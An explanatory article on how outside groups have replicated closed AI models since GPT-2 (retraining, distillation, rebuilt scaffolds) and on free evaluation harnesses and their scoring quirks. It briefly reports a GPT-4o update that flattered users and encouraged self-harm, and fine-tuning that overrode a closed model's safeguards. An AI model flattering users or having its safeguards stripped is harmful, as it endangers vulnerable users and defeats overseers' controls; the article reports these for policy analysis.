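# Open-source replication of proprietary AI models and the spread of capability evaluation tools

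## Open models, copies and the tests that compare them

In open-source replication of proprietary AI models, outsiders build a model or system that matches a closed one on stated measures without having the closed model's files. Universities, start-ups, non-profit institutes and volunteers have done this since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. Many of the same people have also written and given away software that measures what a model can do. The two efforts depend on each other, since nobody can show that a model matches a closed one without a test to compare them.

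Some replicators want to lower their costs or keep sensitive data on their own machines. Academics have often wanted a model that will remain available. In early 2023, OpenAI withdrew its programming model Codex from its service with three days' notice. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) estimated in *Opening up ChatGPT* that this undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers.

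### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this trillions of times. The parameters' final values are the model's weights, which contain whatever the model has learned. A comparatively short program, usually public, then uses the weights to turn a prompt into an answer.

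A model's weights are ordinary files. The largest model in the K2-Horizon family has 375 billion parameters, and its weights take up 758 gigabytes (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi, 2026, *K2-Horizon*). They fit on one consumer hard drive, although running the model takes a server with several specialised processors. A developer may spend months and a great deal of money producing the weights, but anyone who has the files can copy them for almost nothing.

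AI models differ mainly in who may have their weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. When someone uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, their prompt goes to a server and the answer comes back, but the weights stay on the server. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It describes the model as "3T-class", meaning that it has roughly three trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). A company can have both kinds of model. OpenAI, for instance, has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

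A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. K2-Horizon is the largest recent case. The K2 Team published six models along with 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of data and 17 code repositories. Eric Xing, founder of the Abu Dhabi institute that released the models, told Reuters that researchers could use these to retrace the development and reproduce the results (carried by CNA as *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). A Swiss public project has done something similar on a smaller scale with its Apertus models.

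Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term for AI systems whose makers also share the training code and disclose what the training data consisted of. Few releases meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition requires. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, classes 14 as open source or reproducible and 27 as open-weight only. The two reports use different samples, neither of them exhaustive, and the audit accepts "information supporting external reproduction", whereas Mozilla requires the data recipe itself. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that openness comes in degrees in practice, giving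 the example of Nvidia, which releases much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the model from which K3.1 Pro derives, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Terms like these bind only by contract and do not technically prevent anyone from running the model. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of them.

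Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still perform worse than open-weight ones, while the most capable models remain closed. People who try to replicate a model therefore nearly always choose a closed one.

### Three ways to copy a closed model

The oldest way to replicate a model is to train a new one using what the developer has published about the original's design and training. Replicators need access to the original only to compare scores at the end, but they must do all the training themselves. The K2 Team's account of its flagship model illustrates the work involved. The team first ran small experiments to settle the learning rates and the mix of data, because a mistake in the full run would be too expensive. It then trained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens of text, followed by 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while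 increasing the length of text the model could process at once. Next, it trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Finally, it merged the specialists into one model and used worked examples to correct the remaining weaknesses.

A smaller organisation can afford some form of retraining. Arcee AI, a little-known Silicon Valley start-up, bet much of its remaining cash on an open-weight model and completed the main training run in 33 days, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Lack of information is a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Liesenfeld and colleagues complained in 2023 that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 held the bare minimum of technical documentation, and the K2 Team considers training-data pipelines the part that even open releases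 disclose least often. Replicators therefore fill the gaps by guesswork and experiment. The result is a new model of the same general kind, perhaps with similar scores, but with different weights, knowledge and behaviour. It lacks the original's safeguards (trained refusals, filters and rules about who may use it) unless the replicator builds equivalents.

The second route is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on data produced by another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the replicator sends a large set of prompts to the closed model, which acts as the teacher, and trains the student to produce the same answers. A fuller version also uses the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token, but closed services seldom expose these in full. Several early alternatives to ChatGPT were built this way. To make the Baize data set, its creators took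 questions from online knowledge bases and had ChatGPT hold conversations with itself about them.

The student is usually an existing open-weight model, so distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch. It still requires access to the teacher, money for queries and well-chosen prompts. The student can learn a style of answering, how to follow instructions and, where the teacher's answers show the working, methods of solving problems. It learns little about topics the queries didn't cover, and a small student may lack the capacity to store what a large teacher knows. The student also tends to inherit the obligations attached to its training data. Baize's creators allowed research use only, yet Liesenfeld and colleagues found its models and data in several popular systems, including the Falcon models, which their developer advertised for commercial use.

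Distillation is not suspect in itself, since developers routinely distil their own models. The K2 Team finished the smallest K2-Horizon model in this way, using several teachers. US laboratories object to others distilling their models at scale and without consent, which they call "adversarial distillation".

The third route is to rebuild the scaffold, the software around the model, without changing the model itself. A scaffold gives a model tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, keeps notes between steps and lets the model try again after a failure. Much of what users see in a commercial research assistant or coding agent comes from this layer. A competent programmer can write a scaffold with hardly any computing power and no training data. It can be attached to an open-weight model, or to a closed one through its provider's service. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, released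 research agents of this kind for science and the web in late 2026.

A rebuilt scaffold can reproduce the way a product works, but it cannot supply skill that the underlying model lacks. Models also work better in some scaffolds than in others. When the K2 Team tested its merged flagship, one weakness it found was in handling unfamiliar formats for running agents, and the team had to put the model through another round of training to address it. A scaffold around a closed model also depends on that model's developer. Liesenfeld and colleagues found that many of the supposedly open projects of 2023 were wrappers around closed models.

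Theft differs from all three because the thief, whether an outsider who breaks into the developer's servers or an employee who takes the file, gets the closed model itself, with all its abilities and none of the cost of training. A replicator never has the file and produces a model whose resemblance to the original still has to be measured. Better computer security can stop a thief, but not a rival who has read the paper or paid for an account.

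### Who tests, and what a test can settle

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks, gives the model tools and a limit on time or attempts, and scores the results by a fixed rule. An evaluation harness is software that runs this process the same way for every model. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance, so a low score may reflect only weak elicitation.

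Developers do most of the testing and publish the results they like. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports a gain over its previous model on its own benchmark, which outsiders have no obvious way to check. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests, sometimes before a model's release and by agreement with the developer. Among independent evaluators, METR measures how long a task a model can complete, in human working time, and Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. Hobbyists with a suitable machine can run a free harness on a downloaded model, and visitors to the site LMArena vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

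The developer of a closed model can test it with its safeguards switched off, but outside evaluators can normally test only the deployed service, including its filters and other components. Mozilla warns that the index scores it cites for two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for whole deployed systems, including fallbacks that pass some requests to another model. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model as closely as its developer can because the weights are available to everyone.

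Whether a copy matches its original also depends on the test. The K2 Team's flagship scored above GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests the use of software tools, but the team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main gap. In September 2026, Mozilla derived from METR's data that open models lag behind closed ones by about four months. A single figure like this averages over such differences.

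### Where an overseer can act

A government or safety team that wants to limit harm from a powerful closed model can intervene at four points. A public copy of similar ability affects some of these points more than others.

| Point of action | With a closed model | Once a comparable model is free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Watch very large training runs, or set conditions on them | Still catches those who train from scratch; largely misses distillation into an existing model and rebuilt scaffolds |
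| Testing before release | Examine the model, then delay or refuse its release | Still possible, once, before publication; does not cover what users later make of the model |
| Weight security | Protect the file against theft | Pointless for the public model; the original's file stays secret, but its secrecy protects less |
| The service | Check users, filter requests, watch for abuse, withdraw the model | Gone for the public model |

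The largest loss, shown in the last row, is the developer's control over a model after release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list identity checks on users, restrictions on a model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where it runs, all of which depend on the developer controlling how users access the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Even if a developer takes down its own download page, existing copies keep working and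 circulating.

The remaining precautions have to be taken before publication. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, and release it in stages. Tse and colleagues cite the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.AI, first had selected security partners examine it, then gave wider access through a service, and released the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's description of its own conduct, though the sequence is sensible. The framework also acknowledges that open and closed models differ less clearly than the table suggests, because customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service (train it further on their own data) have sometimes overridden its safeguards.

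Releasing a model's weights also has benefits, because outsiders can check the developer's claims, look for flaws and study how the model works inside more fully than a closed service allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to weigh these benefits against the risks, which is to consider marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Much of the argument then depends on measurement, and the date and quality of each copy become important.

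Two questions follow about the history since 2019: how quickly and faithfully outsiders have copied closed models, and whether free evaluation tools help overseers more than they help replicators. The first matters because control over a service delays others only for as long as copying takes. The second arises because a replicator can use the same harness that a government institute uses to check a model to see how close a copy has come to the original. An automatic scorer of the kind the K2 Team used in reinforcement learning can train a model as well as grade it.

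## 2019 to 2022: outside groups retrain GPT-2 and GPT-3

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the data, the training code and the weights of the larger models.

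When OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them. It expected the decision to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give other researchers time to discuss the consequences.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, an approach it called staged release. Because larger models tend to write more coherently, the company published four versions from smallest to largest and looked for misuse between releases. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the risks under agreements with OpenAI. EFF, the American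 digital-rights group, did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Some evidence arrived during the nine months. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the best samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. However, the full model's text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version. Readers gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

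### Two students rebuild it

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published one, which *OpenGPT-2* describes as the work of two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling.

The students first had to reconstruct the training data. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with a minimum number of votes, but had given few details of how it cleaned the text. The students took links from a public archive of Reddit, discarded those that led to videos and PDFs, and left out Wikipedia because several tests draw on it. They extracted the text from the remaining pages, kept only what was in English, removed near-duplicates and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens. A sample that OpenAI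 later released showed that its own data differed, with some documents of only 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. The students published their collection as the OpenWebTextCorpus.

The Brown students adapted published code for Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that generates and detects fake news. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of its settings. They estimated that the computing for training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google had donated the processors. They noted that slower hardware would be cheaper.

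OpenGPT-2 achieved perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets the students tried. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. Similar perplexities are reasonable evidence that the students had built a model of the same general quality, but they do not establish that the two models wrote equally convincing fake news, the ability that had worried OpenAI.

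Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that secrecy offered little protection, since many interested parties could replicate GPT-2 if two beginners could. They also considered large language models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and thought defenders should have one. OpenAI also gave detection as a reason for the final release in November. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone, and the company conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

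Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. He announced that he would publish the result but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and the Israeli company AI21 also held back larger models. This voluntary restraint depended on every capable group agreeing, however, and the Brown students ended OpenAI's control over models of this kind after six months rather than nine. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it.

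It is harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and found some people discussing misuse, but no evidence that they were building tools for it. The staff attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They admitted that such monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals. In November, more than two months after OpenGPT-2 became public, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. The early delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2's writing may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation, writing that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more coherent.

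### EleutherAI and the Pile

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it as a service and kept the weights private, but published the design and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step may adjust the weights.

That July, a group of volunteers set up a server on the chat platform Discord to build a public replica. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, read the technical discussions and start contributing. This openness also caused problems. Volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and better-funded groups could take an idea from the server and publish first.

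OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI assembled its own collection, the Pile, which holds more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a mixture of medical papers, patents, court opinions, books, computer code, YouTube subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. EleutherAI repeated some of the better sources to give them more weight, as OpenAI had done. The mixture still differed considerably from GPT-3's web pages, books and Wikipedia, and Black and colleagues considered the training data the biggest known source of uncertainty in comparing GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-3.

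In 2021, EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 and was then the largest English language model anyone could download. The group also wrote software for testing models, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which other developers soon adopted.

Black and colleagues based some of the 20-billion-parameter model's training settings on OpenAI's paper. Developers usually look for good hyperparameters by running many trials, which the team could not do at this size. OpenAI had published learning rates for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the team chose a value in between. They also copied GPT-3's batch size, about 3.15 million tokens, and trained the model for 150,000 steps.

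GPT-NeoX-20B represents word order differently from GPT-3, and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles the long runs of spaces in computer code more efficiently. To keep the programming simple, the team left out the sparse layers that GPT-3 used alongside ordinary ones. A programming error also gave each layer two separate normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range, instead of the shared one the team had intended. They noticed the error too late to start again, but small experiments later suggested that it did no harm. Because of these differences, they thought the hyperparameters they had borrowed were almost certainly not the best ones for their model.

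Cost also limited EleutherAI's comparison of its model, GPT-NeoX-20B, with GPT-3. OpenAI charged for each query, so the group tested GPT-3 only without worked examples in the prompt and took its scores for five-example prompts from another paper. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the models it was selling, so EleutherAI relied on an estimate. The group could make a fuller comparison with FairSeq, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had published. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four, and about the same on the rest. It was still weaker than the full GPT-3.

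Black and colleagues defended the release by arguing that researchers outside a few companies needed large models to study their flaws, and that earlier public models had already made several such studies possible. They also thought that the governments and companies able to train large models were far more likely to cause large-scale harm than a random individual. This is a fair objection to trusting only the owners of such models, but it doesn't show that adding more users is safe. The group acknowledged that the release might speed up work on more capable models, but judged the benefits to be greater.

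### How far short it fell

A simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing that a training run requires:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Laws that single out models by their training compute use the same kind of count.

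OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 150,000 steps, or roughly 472 billion tokens. The table also includes a model of GPT-J's size, assuming it processed the same number of tokens as GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | GPT-3's total as a multiple |
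|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 5.6 |
| A model of GPT-J's size | 6 billion | 472 billion (assumed) | 1.7 × 10²² | 19 |
| A smaller model with GPT-3's predicted loss | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3 |

These figures largely explain why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 Nvidia A100 processors, each of which sustained about 117 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the formula implies that training GPT-NeoX-20B took at least two months. A model with as many parameters and training tokens as GPT-3 would have taken nearly eleven months on the same processors, if they had sustained the same speed.

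EleutherAI might have come closer to GPT-3 with the same number of parameters by training on more text. In March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B's release, DeepMind researchers published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By their formula, a 15-billion-parameter model should match GPT-3's loss (its average error in predicting text) after training on 1.17 trillion tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B was larger but had processed less than half as much text. Longer training would have required more computing power than EleutherAI used, and a similar loss does not guarantee similar scores on every task.

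### Meta's replica and BLOOM

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 that its developers openly described as a replication. It had the same number of parameters as GPT-3. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study completed at the end of 2022, found that it scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Cottier counted this as a match, although he called his 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. Meta published the training code, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people in universities, government and industry could obtain them.

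Meta also published the logbook its engineers kept during about eleven weeks of work. Papers on large models usually omit failed attempts, though a team planning its own run can learn a good deal from them. OPT-175B also benefited from earlier releases, since its training data included part of EleutherAI's Pile.

OPT-175B cost far less than GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. With experiments and failed attempts included, his estimates were $49 million and $6 million. He also counted a core team of 25 people at OpenAI and 11 at Meta. Better hardware accounts for much of the saving, since the processors Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used two years earlier. Free software for spreading a model across many processors also made the job easier.

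BigScience, a project of hundreds of researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM in the summer of 2022. French state research agencies contributed more than $3 million worth of computing. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, but BigScience had not set out to reproduce OpenAI's model. Anyone could download BLOOM's weights under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. In August, Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI, now known as Z.AI, announced GLM-130B. Users needed approval to download the model, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3.

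Image generators went through a similar sequence in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and kept its weights closed. Stability AI, a start-up that also supported EleutherAI, then backed Stable Diffusion, which also generated images from text but came from a separate line of research and was not a reconstruction of DALL-E 2. Stability AI planned a staged release, beginning with a hosted service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. The leak cut short the period Stability AI had set aside for safety work, whereas OpenAI had kept to its timetable for GPT-2 because that model's weights stayed secret.

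### What sped copying up and what slowed it

Cottier examined nine cases, including GPT-3 itself, to learn how GPT-3-like models had reached other developers. He called a model GPT-3-like if it was a conventional text predictor trained with at least 10²³ operations. GPT-NeoX-20B does not meet this definition.

Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not release it. Outside researchers waited 23 months, by Cottier's count, for OPT-175B. Until then, other developers had built similar models mainly by adapting published methods in their own research, and none had made the weights widely available. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built a GPT-3-like model by itself. The developers that succeeded were well-funded companies or had worked with one.

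Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by engineers with experience of training at this scale. Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Data and ideas mattered less because data was comparatively cheap and OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas. Rethink Priorities also gives estimates of how much particular disclosures, or the lack of them, affected EleutherAI and Meta:

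| Disclosure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | Shortened the GPT-NeoX-20B project by one month (range: zero to three months) |
| Training code for a comparable model, which nobody had published | Its absence delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six months) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six weeks) |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it, which nobody had published | Their absence delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (one to ten weeks) |

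The table suggests that withholding code and data hinders a volunteer group much more than a large company, and that withholding either had little effect compared with the cost of computing. The effects of publishing them can accumulate, however. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way published datasets, tools and smaller models make the next model easier to build, as the Pile did for OPT-175B.

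Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up replication, followed by donated computing and free training software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors to build something like GPT-3, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful it would be. They learned from OpenAI's results that scaling up was worth the money. A developer that keeps its weights secret but advertises what the model can do may therefore encourage its strongest competitors to build their own.

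His policy conclusion was nearly the opposite of EleutherAI's. He wanted fewer developers near the frontier, more secrecy about important technical insights and no further open releases of large datasets. Part of his argument was that using a model is much cheaper than making one. He estimated that generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM would cost about $240 in computing, while the same amount of text from GPT-3 would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's service. Even the largest use he considered practical would cost only about a fifth as much as developing the model, so cost will stop very few people from using a model once its weights are public.

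The time lags are the study's most reliable findings because they are based mostly on publication dates. The costs and delays are much less certain. Cottier interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts, but warned that many of his figures could be far off and that he was generalising from a few models of one type.

### A forecast of continued openness

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had all presented their releases as a response to the secrecy of the leading laboratories. Cottier expected developers to keep releasing models for this reason for at least five years. That required some developer to stay within a year of the best models and want to share its own, which he considered 70% likely. It also required researchers without access to keep asking for it, which he considered 80% likely. Beyond five years, he thought it more likely than not that the supply of such models would shrink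 substantially, either because the leaders were too far ahead or because other developers considered publication too dangerous.

Nearly four years later, Cottier's forecast is holding up well, although different companies are releasing the models. He gave Meta as an example of a developer that might keep pace, but by late 2026 Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.AI were publishing some of the strongest open-weight models. Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag is well within his one-year limit. These companies may also have different reasons for publishing than developers had in 2022. Moonshot's licence terms for Kimi K3 suggest that it hopes to make money from the model. Such a company might keep publishing even if frustrated academics stopped asking, but it might stop if its business failed.

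Cottier also gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers, which he identified as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average publish less. OpenAI moved in that direction within months. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 was so sparse that replicators could not borrow the model's settings as EleutherAI had borrowed GPT-3's. They could still pay for access to OpenAI's models and collect the answers.

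## 2020 to 2024: evaluation software becomes free to use

### A shared yardstick

Groups that rebuilt closed models had to show how close they had come, which was difficult while every developer tested models in its own way. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 explained most of the company's testing methods, some of them only in an appendix, but OpenAI did not publish the code. Replicators had to rewrite the tests from the description, and two careful people could write them differently. Outsiders could not check some comparisons. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta, which compared its first LLaMA models with PaLM and Chinchilla using scores copied from those models' developers because it could not run either model itself.

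Phang and colleagues recall that EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness came out of the group's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain it, let users choose the tests and concentrate on making any test run the same way each time on any model. Each test specifies the source of the questions, the wording of the prompt and the rule for scoring the model's output. A user can change the wording by editing one line of a file, then publish the file and the harness's version number so that others can repeat the test. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval* documentation, hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including Nvidia and Cohere, have used the software.

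The maintainers had to settle many small questions of wording and scoring. Where practice varied, they usually followed the people who train large models, because they had found those people hard to persuade and because outsiders who couldn't run a company's model had to match its methods to get a fair comparison. The companies whose models others were copying therefore strongly influenced how everyone measured the copies.

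### How the harness scores a multiple-choice question

A program cannot easily mark a free-form answer, because people can word the same correct answer in many ways. The best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the very things under test. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty, and the harness can score them without having the model write anything:

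1. The harness joins the question to one of the options and passes the whole text through the model.
2. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The harness looks up the probabilities of the tokens that the option actually contains.
3. It takes the logarithm of each of these probabilities and adds them up. The total is the option's log-probability, which measures how likely the model would be to write exactly that option after the question.
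4. It does the same for the other options and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

For a question *x* and an option made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the total is:

log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

Probabilities below one have negative logarithms, so each extra token lowers the total and long answers tend to lose to short ones. To compensate, the harness also reports a normalised result, which is each option's total divided by its length in bytes. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so dividing by tokens instead of bytes could give them different scores even if both assigned each answer the same probability.

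Here is an invented example, in which the question is "Why does the Moon shine?"

| Option | Log-probability of each token | Total | Length in bytes | Total divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It burns. | −1.0, −3.4, −0.1 | −4.5 | 9 | −0.50 |
| It reflects sunlight. | −1.0, −2.6, −2.3, −0.4 | −6.3 | 21 | −0.30 |
| It is hot. | −1.0, −1.5, −4.2, −0.3 | −7.0 | 10 | −0.70 |

When the harness compares totals, it records "It burns" as the model's answer and marks it wrong. After normalisation, it records "It reflects sunlight" and marks it right. The model had assigned "reflects" a higher probability than "burns" as the second word, but the correct option was one word longer, which brought its total below that of "It burns".

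Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. The paper proposes a third rule, which corrects for length using an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be.

Scoring by log-probability works on any open-weight model, but many closed services do not provide the probabilities. An evaluator then has to let the closed model write an answer and search the text for its choice, so the score again depends on how the model words its answer. The evaluator also has to pay for every query, which is hardest on independent researchers. As a result, replicators often could not run the same test on the original and the copy, and had to rely on the original developer's figures.

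### One model, two MMLU scores

MMLU is a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history. In 2023, Hugging Face was using the harness to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Users noticed that the LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that ran the same questions: the test creators' code, Stanford's HELM and the harness.

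| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | Harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs also scored answers differently. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the model's most probable output, so a model got no credit when that output was an unrelated word. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together. Volunteers later changed the harness to work like the original code, and its scores then matched.

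The harness had ranked Falcon-40B above both LLaMA models, while the other two programs ranked it below them. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly, tested it with the harness and compared the result with Meta's published figure would have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher on the harness than on the other programs, where it barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. Biderman and colleagues found a larger difference on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% when the harness compared the full text of the answers, but 26.5% when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to choose a letter, because it failed to follow that format. They write that if the lettered format had been standard in 2020, EleutherAI could plausibly have decided that its training data was worthless and then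 wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

Regulators who use test scores face the same difficulty. A rule for models that score above 60% on MMLU would have covered LLaMA-65B under two of these programs and exempted it under the third. The rule would have to specify the software version, the prompt, the number of worked examples and the method of reading the answer. It would also have to specify whether to average all the questions or the 57 subject scores, because the choice moves an MMLU result by several percentage points. Small tests also need repeated runs. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has only 164 problems, so a small improvement may disappear on a second run.

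### Public rankings

Other projects broadened what people tested. Google researchers coordinated BIG-bench, published in 2022. About 450 contributors wrote its 204 tasks, which include logic puzzles and guessing films from emoji. HELM, released later that year, ran 30 models through the same tests and measured bias, toxicity and robustness as well as accuracy. Stanford CRFM, which created HELM, later applied the same approach to MMLU. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises developers for reporting scores obtained with non-standard prompts, citing Google's blog post on Gemini. CRFM used one simple style of prompt for every model and published all the prompts and predictions.

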